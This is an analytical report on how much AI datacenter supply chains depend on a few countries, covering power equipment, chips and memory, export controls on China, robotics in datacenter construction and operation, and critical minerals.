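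Individual datacenter projects have been delayed for different reasons. At a site in New Jersey, suppliers' late deliveries added two months to a four-month schedule, and installing the equipment then took longer than that. At Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, finished buildings have no power because the developers still need an air permit for the on-site power plant, according to KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026). Regulators have also held up the project's gas pipeline. Oracle's campus in Wisconsin is waiting for approval of a transmission line, and TechRadar's *Why Oracle’s 1.3GW Project Lighthouse may not see full power until 2029* reports that the review has started over.

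Equipment shortages are thus one of several causes of the delays. Dependence on China explains few of the delays, if any. None of the delays that Knuhtsen and colleagues trace involved a Chinese supplier refusing to ship, and they find that Chinese manufacturers are quietly easing the shortage. For example, xAI probably uses transformers or breakers from the Chinese firm Sieyuan. Mint's *Power equipment makers struggle to keep pace with India’s data centre boom* reports similar pressure on manufacturers in India, which suggests that the demand is worldwide. Dependence on China would matter if it stopped selling, because the shortage leaves buyers with few alternatives.

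### When will new transformer factories open?

American demand for substation transformers rose by 116 per cent between 2019 and 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie figures that Dunlop cites, and prices rose by about 80 per cent in five years. Sightline reports waits of up to five years for transformers, compared with 24 to 30 months before 2020. Wood Mackenzie's survey found average waits of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power plants to the grid, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026). The 128-week average is about 29 months, which is within Sightline's pre-2020 range. Either the two firms count different transformers, or the typical wait has grown much less than the longest one.

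Manufacturers are building plants in the United States. The Machine Behind AI, a website, lists the first three of these, and Kowalski describes the last:

| Company | Plant | Investment | Production starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Energy | Charlotte, North Carolina | $150 million | early 2027 |
| Eaton | South Carolina | $340 million | 2027 |
| Hitachi Energy | South Boston, Virginia | $457 million | 2028 |
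| Hitachi Energy | Gallman, Mississippi | $528 million | 2029 |

South Korea's Hyosung has spent roughly $300 million buying and expanding a Memphis plant that will make transformers for the highest voltages, according to SlashGear's *As Data Centers Continue To Strain The Power Grid*. Idaho National Laboratory says the United States lacks capacity to make extra-high-voltage units, so the plant should narrow that gap.

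It is unclear whether this will be enough. Siemens Energy plans to increase its transformer capacity by 50 per cent by 2030, but demand would grow by about two-thirds in four years if it kept rising at the American pace of 2019 to 2025. *The Machine Behind AI* forecasts that supply will match demand between 2028 and 2030. Trapnell (2026) reports in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* that researchers at Johns Hopkins University expect acute shortages by 2030. Their forecast depends on how many of the announced datacenters get built, which also makes the figures for delays uncertain.

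### How much leverage does each part give?

Transformers give China moderate leverage over the United States. Knuhtsen and colleagues say expanding production takes two to three years. If American buyers needed 100 transformers a month, a Chinese cut-off removed 15 of them, and other makers took two years to start raising monthly output by one unit each month, buyers would need nearly five months' stock to cover the shortfall. If the cut-off removed 30, closer to the Chinese share Bloomberg reports for some categories, they would need almost a year's stock. Few buyers can hold such a reserve because each large transformer suits a particular site. Crusoe has resorted to refurbishing transformers from closed power plants.

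China would also lose little from a cut-off. Many Chinese makers have full order books through 2027, according to Powell, so they could sell the units elsewhere. Those sales would free some capacity at other factories for American buyers, which would reduce the shortage. Beijing could easily track the largest units but would have trouble stopping smaller ones from passing through Vietnam or Thailand. Existing datacenters would keep running because transformers last for decades, so the shortage would affect new sites.

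China supplies too small a share of American switchgear imports to have much leverage outside the few categories that Bloomberg mentions. Mexico could do far more damage by closing its border, but its factories depend on American customers, and many belong to American and European companies.

Lithium-ion batteries most clearly meet the market-share test, and replacing Chinese supply would take years because China has a near-monopoly on LFP cathodes. Some buyers hold stocks because they rushed to import batteries before new American restrictions took effect. A cut-off would still do limited damage, since a site can run without a large battery, though it might wait longer for a grid connection. Chinese makers have more to lose from cutting off batteries than transformers. Their margins on exported storage systems are three to five times those at home, according to Bank of America research that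 the coalition cites. Beijing could avoid much of that loss by withholding only cathode material, which would stop American cell factories while Chinese firms kept selling finished batteries.

Inverters give China similar leverage over solar farms and large batteries. They give it less leverage inside the datacenter, where Western companies such as Vertiv and Schneider Electric supply backup systems with built-in inverters.

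Gas turbines give leverage mainly to their manufacturers. The three leading makers can raise prices and choose whom to serve first, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report that buyers of on-site power systems now pay 10 to 15 per cent up front to hold a place in the queue. The American, German and Japanese governments could in principle block exports, but doing so against one another's datacenters would hurt their own manufacturers and invite retaliation. None of them could do much harm to China this way, because it generates most of its electricity from coal.

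## How much do chips, memory and servers depend on a few countries?

All the most advanced accelerators depend on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and most also depend on factories in Taiwan. Chipmaking is more concentrated than the production of transceivers, cooling or power equipment. The United States and its allies control the key steps in chipmaking and have used that control to keep advanced chips from China. But American datacenters also depend on Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

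### The steps in making an accelerator

Nvidia designs its accelerators, and other companies manufacture them. A chipmaker, usually TSMC, builds each chip in layers on a silicon wafer and prints each layer's pattern with light. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, while the best older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nanometres. A factory can print fine patterns with DUV by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure takes time and adds errors. Advanced packaging then joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and assemblers build the packages into servers and racks.

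The shares and most of the firm scores in this table come from Akimitsu. The country scores and the minimum for accelerators follow from those shares.

| Step | Leading supplier | HHI by firm | HHI by home country |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Leading-edge chipmaking | Taiwan, 92% | not given | at least 8,460 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | at least 8,100 |
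| AI accelerators | Nvidia, 86% | at least 7,400 | at least 7,400 |
| HBM | SK Hynix, about 57% | 4,174 | about 6,600 |

Only the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in quantity. Because two of the three are South Korean, the concentration score for memory is more than half again as high when calculated by country instead of by company. Taiwan's share of leading-edge chipmaking is the least reliable figure because Akimitsu takes it from a 2021 study. TSMC has since started production in Arizona, so the share may now be lower.

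Some inputs are obscure. The base under a packaged chip contains a glass cloth that barely expands when heated, and the Japanese company Nittobo makes most of it. Chip factories also cool wafers with helium, which comes mainly from the United States and Qatar. In a shortage, chipmakers could outbid most other users of helium, but they would have more trouble getting the cloth because many rival bidders would also be makers of advanced chips.

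Server assembly is easier to move. The United States imports more than 95 per cent of its servers, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, which does not give a source for the figure. The coalition's trade data are more reliable, although the customs category also includes other computers. China supplied 51 per cent of these imports in 2020 and 4 per cent in 2025. Mexico now supplies 36 per cent, Taiwan 34 and Vietnam 14. Over the same period, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which measures concentration, fell from about 3,300 to 2,700 by country. This understates the dependence on Taiwan, because a server assembled in Mexico usually contains accelerators that TSMC made and packaged.

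### What the United States and its allies withhold

Under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The United States began restricting advanced chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022 and tightened the rules every year until December 2024. The Netherlands began requiring export licences for the most advanced DUV machines in 2023. In 2024 it added two older models that can still make fairly advanced chips, according to Evertiq's *China ‘dissatisfied’ with Dutch controls on ASML chipmaking tools*.

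The December 2024 rule added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking tools to the list of controlled exports. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that it also extended American jurisdiction to more goods made abroad. The United States argues that its export law covers foreign products made with American technology or equipment. Without that argument, it could restrict Micron's memory but would have to ask South Korea to restrict SK Hynix's.

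In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened the chip rules by no longer presuming that it would refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval if an American laboratory tests the chips, American buyers face no delay, and shipments to China stay within half the number sold in the United States. The H200 belongs to the older Hopper generation, and more powerful chips, including the current Blackwell and Rubin generations, still face a presumption of refusal. Guidance from BIS (2026) tightened the rules by making clear that the licence requirement covers companies headquartered in China wherever they install the chips.

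On 19 November the government extended its controls to computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Exporters now need a licence to supply any datacenter that gives these companies remote access to more than a set amount of computing, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that BIS uses for a chip's speed. About 570 chips at the upper limit of the January rule would reach it. Most sales of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates now need a licence too. The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

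A court might not uphold all of this. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had asked Congress for a law giving it authority over remote access (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). Congress has not passed that law.

Export controls on chipmaking tools are still in dispute. American toolmakers cannot service machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The proposed MATCH Act would make the existing tool controls permanent, ban most remaining DUV sales and end foreign servicing. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) reports that allies would have eight months to comply and that Congress will soon decide whether to attach the bill to the annual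 defence bill. The Dutch government has rejected the act as a breach of its sovereignty.

### How much have the controls slowed China?

According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia has computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators, or about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing single sites probably understates the gap between China and the United States, because Huawei can gather much of its output in one place while American companies fill many large sites at once.

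Memory is the main limit on Huawei's output. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte, which would make its output roughly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 new Chinese memory factories should narrow the gap in memory supply to 11 times, but the gap in computing per gigabyte should widen to 9 times, so Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much. Even if Huawei then smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, roughly matching Nvidia's supply, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing.

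The lack of EUV machines raises the cost of making advanced chips. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, uses DUV machines to make Huawei's Ascend 950. Industry insiders cited by the Hindustan Times estimate that about 40 per cent of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80 per cent. Each working chip therefore takes about twice as much factory capacity, even before counting the repeated exposures that DUV requires.

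But Chinese companies have found other ways to get computing power. Remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026, according to an Institute for Progress estimate cited in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026). The estimate predates the November rule, which should lower that share if exporters and datacenters comply. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which cannot legally be sent to China.

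DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models. Answering users' questions is easier to spread over many weaker chips than training a large model is, so DeepSeek may be using Huawei chips to answer questions and Nvidia chips to train. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, which gives developers another reason to train on Western ones. However, the delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats whether this is technically plausible as an open question.

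The strongest argument against the export controls is that they push China to do without American technology. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress in December that a ban on all chip sales would speed up China's own industry. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that selling chips would help that industry (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026)). Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia wants the sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. The record for chipmaking tools partly supports Huang. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026.

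The record for chips supports Huang less, because Beijing has limited purchases even when Washington allowed them. About 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November for permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). An H200 is about as fast at arithmetic as an H100, so those chips would provide more than seven times Horinger's computing power. The Chinese government evidently values a protected market for domestic chipmakers more than the extra computing power, and it might have pursued the same policy without American controls. Nvidia has since stopped shipping Hopper products to China and has not explained why.

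### Who gets Nvidia's scarce chips?

Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of datacenter products in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). It still cannot meet demand. New orders for its B300 accelerator take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to supply-chain sources cited in eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays*. Part of Nvidia's advantage is its access to supplies. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, has said that the company's finances let it reserve memory, wafers and packaging capacity, as iTZine's *Глава Nvidia заявил, что дефицит комплектующих — «просто чудесно» для компании* reports. A smaller rival with a good design may be unable to get it manufactured.

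A supplier with a long queue can choose whom to serve first, which gives buyers a reason to order early. Amazon used to pay for racks when it installed them but now pays on receipt, and it spent about $5 billion this way in August 2026, according to a Business Insider report described in TechRadar's *Is the GPU stock crisis down to real shortages*. Some of those racks sit in warehouses because Amazon lacks the electricity to run them. The analyst Ed Zitron thinks Nvidia is deliberately pushing customers to buy more than they need. The known facts also fit a simpler explanation, that buyers facing waits of many months order early to avoid running short later.

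A supplier's allocation of scarce chips can restrict China as tightly as a government rule. The RTX Pro 5500, an Nvidia workstation chip that can run AI models, needs no export licence. Chinese companies have ordered about 6 million of them, worth roughly $70 billion, but expect to receive only about 1 per cent within four months, according to Bloomberg reporting in The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips* (2026). Deliveries may reach 700,000 by the end of 2027, or about 12 per cent of the order (Stockton, *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*, 2026). The reason may be commercial rather than political, since production is limited and Nvidia earns more from its large datacenter chips. But Nvidia also seems to use its position for political ends. The Financial Times reported in November that the company had ordered datacenter clients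 to reduce their exposure to China.

Nvidia has less power over its largest customers. Google designs its own accelerators and rents them to customers, and Microsoft has designed one too, so either can threaten to buy less from Nvidia. Smaller cloud companies don't have that option, and some need Nvidia's financial backing to buy its equipment. The in-house chips do little to reduce dependence on Taiwan, because TSMC makes Google's as well.

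### Taiwan as supplier and target

Taiwan's government could in principle stop exports of the world's best processors, but it has little reason to threaten Washington with a cut-off. Taiwan depends on American military support, and TSMC depends on American customers and on machines, spare parts and engineers from Dutch, Japanese and American suppliers. Taiwan's role in chipmaking mainly gives it a claim on American protection, because its allies would lose so much if the factories stopped.

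China could halt Taiwan's chipmaking without attacking or capturing the factories, by blockading the island and turning back tankers. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and holds only a couple of weeks' supply of liquefied natural gas, which generates a large share of its electricity. A blockade would also trap finished goods on the island, including the servers that make up about a third of American server imports.

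The five tests show that American builders could do little. Suppose a blockade cut off 90 of every 100 accelerators they need each month, and factories elsewhere took two years to add capacity, then raised their monthly output by 3 accelerators each month. Builders would need nearly three years' stock to avoid a shortage. Amazon's warehoused racks are the best-documented reserve. If Amazon added another $3 billion of racks a month after August, as an internal email suggests, and installed none of them, it would have had about $14 billion worth by the end of November, which is what Nvidia sells in 12 days. Existing datacenters would keep running, but almost all expansion would stop until new factories opened.

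A blockade of Taiwan would also hurt China, whose manufacturers buy large numbers of ordinary chips from the island. China would lose less access to the most advanced computing, because American controls already deny its companies most of it. As a side effect, the controls make a blockade slightly less damaging to China, but its leaders would care far more about the military risk and the loss of trade.

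### Leverage over China

The United States and its allies together easily have enough market share to meet the first test of leverage over China, but no single government controls every step. The Netherlands controls EUV and most DUV lithography machines, South Korea controls most high-bandwidth memory, and the United States controls the accelerators. American law also applies to companies in the other countries, but Dutch resistance to the MATCH Act shows that relying on it creates political friction with allies.

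The results of the second and third tests, replacement time and stocks, vary by product. China has no substitute for EUV machines, and its memory makers are still years behind. But it has stockpiled DUV machines. Chinese factories have at least 340, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, and two memory makers hold enough for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). A ban on new sales would therefore work slowly. Ending maintenance would work faster, because the machines' output would degrade within 12 to 18 months. Chinese firms might respond by taking the machines apart to copy them or by hiring ASML's local engineers.

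The cost to sellers also differs. Nvidia's forecast of about $130 billion in revenue next quarter assumes no datacenter chip sales to China. The investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion next year, or 10 to 14 per cent of its current annualised revenue, but Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said other buyers would take the chips (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). ASML has no comparable replacement buyers for its older machines, and earned 19 per cent of its revenue in China in the first nine months of 2026. A ban on selling those machines to China would also hurt users of the chips they make, because China produces about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics.

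Enforcement is the weakest part of export controls. Accelerators are small and valuable, which makes them attractive to smuggle, and a Chinese company can use one in Malaysia without bringing it to China. Governments can control chipmaking tools much more reliably than chips. A lithography machine, for example, is the size of a bus and needs regular visits from its maker.

Most of these controls aim to deny China computing power rather than to win concessions, and they have succeeded, though not completely. They have been less useful for bargaining, since threatening to withhold the H200 achieves little when Beijing is keeping the chip out. Washington did make one trade, suspending a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to the affiliates of listed companies, in exchange for China suspending export restrictions on rare earths. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension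 Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), the rule's text remains in place, and BIS can bring it back without notice.

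## Why does control of robotics matter to datacenters?

Few datacenters depend on robots today. Technicians still make most repairs, and construction crews put up the buildings. Robots do much more in the factories that supply the hardware, and several companies are trying them in server halls and on building sites. China installs more factory robots than the rest of the world combined, and Chinese firms make most of the world's humanoid robots. This gives China little leverage over American datacenters now, but it could give China much more if builders come to rely on robots.

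### Robots inside datacenters

Tape autoloaders have long moved backup tapes without human help, according to Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs*. Later machines travelled around the halls looking for faults. *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems?* (2023) describes a trial in a working datacenter with 140 racks, where a robot raised an ordinary camera and a thermal one as high as 2.4 metres to check the equipment.

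Operators now buy four-legged robots for similar work. Novva Data Centers in Utah uses several Boston Dynamics Spot robots to find overheating power units and failing cooling systems (Jacobs, *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities*). Ghost Robotics, a rival of Boston Dynamics, has robots at a "handful" of datacenters, mainly to guard the perimeter. Both robot makers are based in the United States.

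Repairs are harder to automate. Meta already uses robots to move racks and take inventory, but it is still testing those that swap network cables, reseat hardware and restart servers, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026). The test robots come from Watney Robotics, Canada's Kinova and Switzerland's ABB. They work more slowly than people and need supervision, and Techstrong.it adds that short battery life and dense cabling also limit them. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* reports one worker's estimate that robots could take over 80 per cent of the workload. That figure seems to reflect how much of a technician's day goes on routine tasks, and does not measure what the robots can do now.

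Cables are difficult for robots to handle because they are thin and flexible and hide the ports behind them. Microsoft's *CRAFT* research team is still working in the laboratory, where it has built a robot that removed and replaced every connector on a switch for Nvidia's GB200 machines. In another experiment, one arm parts the cables with a chopstick-like tool while a second arm plugs in a transceiver.

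Chinese humanoids have barely entered American datacenters. Hyperscale Data, which owns a 30-megawatt site in Michigan, plans to buy 143 from the Shanghai company AgiBot for $13.4 million, about $94,000 each, according to ServerNews' *Hyperscale Data откроет «школу» для роботов-гуманоидов в собственном ЦОД*. The first 30 will go to a training laboratory, where they will gather data and learn tasks alongside people. US limits on foreign robots, imposed in July 2026, may affect the plan.

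Replacing technicians with robots would save little money. Meta expects its Hyperion campus in Louisiana to draw about 2 gigawatts at first and to have 1,000 permanent jobs. If each job cost $150,000 a year, roughly Jacobs's figure for a guard, the payroll would be $150 million. By Epoch AI's cost model, a 2-gigawatt datacenter costs about $17 billion a year, so the payroll would be less than 1 per cent of the total. Robots would be worth more to the owner if they repaired faults faster and kept more accelerators working.

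### Robots on building sites

The best-documented construction robot for datacenters, DALE, only drills the holes in concrete floors used to anchor server racks and pipe supports. Stanley Black & Decker (2026), an American toolmaker, began selling it in July under its DEWALT brand. DALE does in seven days a job that takes seven weeks by hand, according to the company's interview in Construction Executive's *DEWALT Unveils New Drilling Robot Designed for Data Centers*.

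DEWALT's autonomous drilling robot had drilled over 90,000 holes by early 2026 (Thorpe, 2026, *DeWalt Debuts Hole-Drilling Autonomous Robot “Boris” for Data Center Construction*) and over 385,000 by October (KultureGeek, *DALE, le robot de chantier qui a déjà percé 385 000 trous*). DEWALT credits it with saving more than 300 weeks over 44 phases of datacenter construction, or about seven weeks a phase, but has not published how it calculated this. A week saved on drilling brings a datacenter's opening forward by a week only if the next crews are ready to start. DEWALT's partner August Robotics, which supplies the autonomous platform, is based in Hong Kong, so Beijing could in principle put pressure on it.

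Outside the buildings, contractors are using 72-ton robotic pile drivers from the American company Built Robotics to build solar power for Hyperion (Ticong, 2026, *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots*). About ten of them do more than half the piling and can drive nearly 1,000 steel piles a day, according to *Robot Konstruksi Otonom, Percepat Pembangunan Infrastruktur Surya Penopang Data Center AI* (2026). The same work would otherwise take three to four times as many people.

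SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, has the most ambitious plans. It agreed in 2025 to buy ABB's robotics business for $5.4 billion and has revealed plans for robots that install servers and replace faulty ones, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It is also setting up a company called Roze to build datacenters with robots. Capacity (2026) reported in May that SoftBank wanted a $100 billion valuation for Roze, which had not yet shipped a product. In August SoftBank backed Gravis Robotics, which automates heavy machinery, in a $200 million deal. *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (Thibault, 2026) reports that small machines doing repetitive tasks have been the most successful so far.

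American builders depend on China for drones. Chinese models are their top choice, according to Construction Dive's *Construction Technology*. A site that lost its drones would have to survey progress from the ground, but work could continue.

### Who makes factory robots?

Factories installed 603,000 industrial robots in 2025, including 354,000 (59 per cent) in China, according to the annual count by the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body (Popa, 2026, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*). The United States installed about 38,500, about a ninth of China's total, and Japan 36,200 (Exame, 2026, *China lidera instalação de robôs industriais com 354 mil novas unidades*).

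These figures show who uses robots, not who makes them. Chinese brands sold 195,000 robots at home in 2025, 55 per cent of the Chinese market and 32 per cent of the world total. Their share of world sales must be somewhat higher, because they also export. Foreign brands sold the other 159,000 in China, and their sales there grew by 27 per cent, faster than those of Chinese brands. The leading foreign makers include Japan's Fanuc and Yaskawa, Switzerland's ABB and Germany's Kuka, which is owned by Midea, the Chinese company that also makes chillers.

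China's electrical and electronics industry bought 96,400 of the robots, more than any other industry, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). That industry makes servers and transceivers, but also phones and televisions, so the number used to make datacenter hardware is unknown. The metal and machinery industry, which would include makers of cold plates, bought 78,700, up 44 per cent.

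Transceiver makers need specialised machines to align lasers and fibres. One of the best-known suppliers, ficonTEC, is a German company owned by China's RoboTechnik. Western transceiver makers that want to expand may therefore need equipment from a Chinese-owned supplier.

### How large is China's lead in humanoids?

Research firms that track humanoid robot shipments disagree about both the total and China's share. The 2025 figures below come from Fortune (2026). IDC's figures come from TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026), and Smart Analytics Global's come from a second TechNode article (2026). Counterpoint's first row comes from Counterpoint Research (2026), and its second from IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026).

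| Tracker | Period | Humanoids shipped | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia (shipments), Barclays (share) | 2025 | over 13,000 | about 85% |
| IDC | first half of 2026 | nearly 25,000 | 77.9% or 95% |
| Smart Analytics Global | first half of 2026 | about 19,100 | over 97% |
| Counterpoint | first half of 2026 | over 22,000 | at least 86% |
| Counterpoint | third quarter of 2026 | over 16,000 | at least 85% |

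Counterpoint's shares are minimums for Chinese makers because they cover only the five largest makers, all of which are Chinese. The most likely explanation for IDC's two figures is that 77.9 per cent is the share of robots that went to buyers in China, while 95 per cent is the share made by Chinese companies.

In the first half, AgiBot had 43 per cent of Counterpoint's total and Unitree of Hangzhou had 31 per cent. Counting only the five largest makers, the HHI by firm was about 2,860. By the third quarter, AgiBot's share had fallen to 28.8 per cent and that of UBTech, another Chinese maker, had risen to 19.8 per cent, which lowered the HHI by firm to about 1,960. The HHI by country was still at least 7,200.

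Few of these robots do factory work. Counterpoint found that entertainment, research and the production of training data accounted for more than 60 per cent of shipments in the first half, and manufacturing for 13 per cent, or about 2,900 robots. Smart Analytics Global classes more than 70 per cent as industrial or commercial, but that could include robots rented out to dance at shopping centres. In December Counterpoint still described factory and warehouse projects as proofs of concept. At the first-half pace, annual shipments of humanoids for manufacturing would equal about 1 per cent of the industrial robots that factories install each year.

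### Gears, motors, sensors and batteries

A robot joint needs a motor and usually a precision gear, which converts the motor's fast spin into slower, more forceful rotation with almost no play. A typical factory arm has six joints, and a humanoid has several times as many. Sensors track the robot's joints and surroundings, and mobile robots also need batteries.

| Part | Country in the lead | Well-known makers |
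|---|---|---|
| Precision gears | Japan | Harmonic Drive Systems, Nabtesco; Leaderdrive (China) is a challenger |
| Motors and their controls | Japan and Germany for the most demanding uses, China in volume | Yaskawa, Siemens, Inovance (China) |
| Image sensors | Japan | Sony |
| Lidar (laser distance sensors) | China | Hesai, RoboSense |
| Batteries | China | CATL, BYD |

Neither side can easily make robots alone. Chinese robot makers have long bought Japanese gears, although domestic ones are replacing them. Some Chinese humanoids, including a version of Unitree's G1, run their AI software on Nvidia computers. American and Japanese makers depend on China for battery cells and for the rare-earth magnets in compact motors.

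### Would more robots mean faster building?

Control of robotics could matter to datacenters mainly because building them takes so much labour. Hyperion needs about 7,500 construction workers, and executives elsewhere blame datacenter delays on shortages of electricians and pipe fitters. If robots could do part of that work, a country with many of them could build datacenters faster. It could also expand its transceiver, cooling and transformer factories without first training thousands of workers. AI models are also getting better at controlling robots, so new datacenters could lead to better robots, which could build more datacenters. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 directs its AI research towards physical uses, with robots as a main source of growth.

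How much time robots save depends on how much of the schedule they can speed up. If they do a share p of it s times as fast, then

new building time / old building time = 1 − p + p / s

Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much a faster processor speeds up a program, also applies to construction robots. Suppose a site takes two years to build and nothing else can happen during seven weeks of drilling. Drilling is then about 7 per cent of the schedule, and a robot that drills seven times as fast shortens the project by about 6 per cent. If robots could do half the schedule three times as fast, the project would be a third shorter. Even infinitely fast robots could save at most half the time, because people would still do the other half at the old speed.

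The main reason to doubt that robotics matters to datacenters is that construction may not be what delays them. Robots on site cannot shorten a six-year queue for a gas turbine or speed up an air permit. They could help in the factories that make power equipment, but manufacturers design large transformers individually, which makes robots hard to use. Construction sites are also among the hardest places for autonomous machines to work, as the title of Athow and Hale (2026), *Construction sites are probably one of the hardest environments*, suggests.

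China's record so far is evidence against a strong link between robotics and datacenter capacity. Its factories have about 2 million robots, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan's, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Yet Huawei's Horinger campus has far less computing capacity than the largest American site, mainly because China lacks advanced chips and memory. Robots may still explain part of China's strength in transceivers and batteries, where it does not face the same export controls.

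The doubts could weaken quickly. Humanoid shipments roughly quadrupled in a year by Counterpoint's count, and Smart Analytics Global projects 500,000 a year by 2030. But factories installed more industrial robots than that in 2025, and the forecast does not show how many humanoids will be able to wire a building.

### Leverage now and later

China easily passes the market-share test for humanoids and holds about a third of the market for factory robots. It fails the replacement test today because people can do the robots' work. A builder that lost its drilling robots could hire workers with hammer drills and would lose about six weeks. That could cost almost $900 million if drilling delayed a whole gigawatt site, but few sites are delayed by only one thing.

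The robots that buyers already own also protect them from a cut-off. Factories now have 5 million robots, equal to more than eight years of installations at the 2025 rate, and these would keep working as long as their owners could get spare parts and software. A cut-off would mainly delay new factories.

An export cut-off would cost Chinese humanoid makers little revenue, since most of their robots probably stay in China. Enforcing it would be harder for Beijing, because foreign partners can resell the robots. For example, a subsidiary of Hyperscale Data has the right to sell AgiBot's humanoids under its own brand.

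Japan and Europe could in principle slow China's factories by withholding robots and gears, but the companies that make them would lose a great deal. China bought at least 39 per cent of the industrial robots that non-Chinese brands sold in 2025. A ban would also speed up the switch to Chinese gears.

China's leverage would grow if builders came to need robots to finish on time. For example, if robots shortened a schedule by a third, a builder who lost them all would take 50% longer than planned, even if enough workers were available. If too few people had gone into the trades, the delay would be much longer. American builders could avoid some of this risk by buying American and Japanese machines, but China could still restrict the batteries and magnets inside them.

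## Which minerals does the hardware need, and how has China used its control of them?

The magnets in a robot's joints and the lasers in a transceiver are made from metals refined mostly in China. China started restricting exports of these metals in 2023 and has since tightened, suspended and extended the restrictions several times. It gained nothing visible from the early measures but more from its rare-earth controls in 2025, when the United States suspended a trade-blacklist rule as part of a truce. Refineries outside China have taken little of its market share so far.

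### What the materials do

Most high-speed datacenter lasers start as a wafer of indium phosphide. Electrons in a semiconductor release energy when they drop across an energy gap. In silicon most of that energy heats the crystal, but in indium phosphide it leaves as light, as Tom's Hardware's *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* explains. The size of the gap sets the wavelength:

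wavelength in nanometres ≈ 1,240 / gap in electronvolts

Indium phosphide has a band gap of 1.34 electronvolts, so it emits light at about 925 nanometres. Datacenter links use light at around 1,310 or 1,550 nanometres, which fibre carries well. Laser makers therefore grow thin layers of related alloys on the wafer, with band gaps of about 0.95 or 0.80 electronvolts. These alloys need a base with the same atomic spacing, which indium phosphide provides.

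Gallium arsenide is also used in datacenter lasers, mainly for short links. Gallium nitride makes compact, efficient power converters. Germanium has several minor uses in optics. Small areas of it on a silicon photonic chip convert incoming light into current, and fibre makers add a little to the core of the glass to keep the light inside.

The rare earths are 17 chemically similar metals. The strongest permanent magnets contain neodymium, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps them from weakening when hot. Compact motors and hard drives use these magnets. Ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, are about a tenth as strong, according to Akimitsu.

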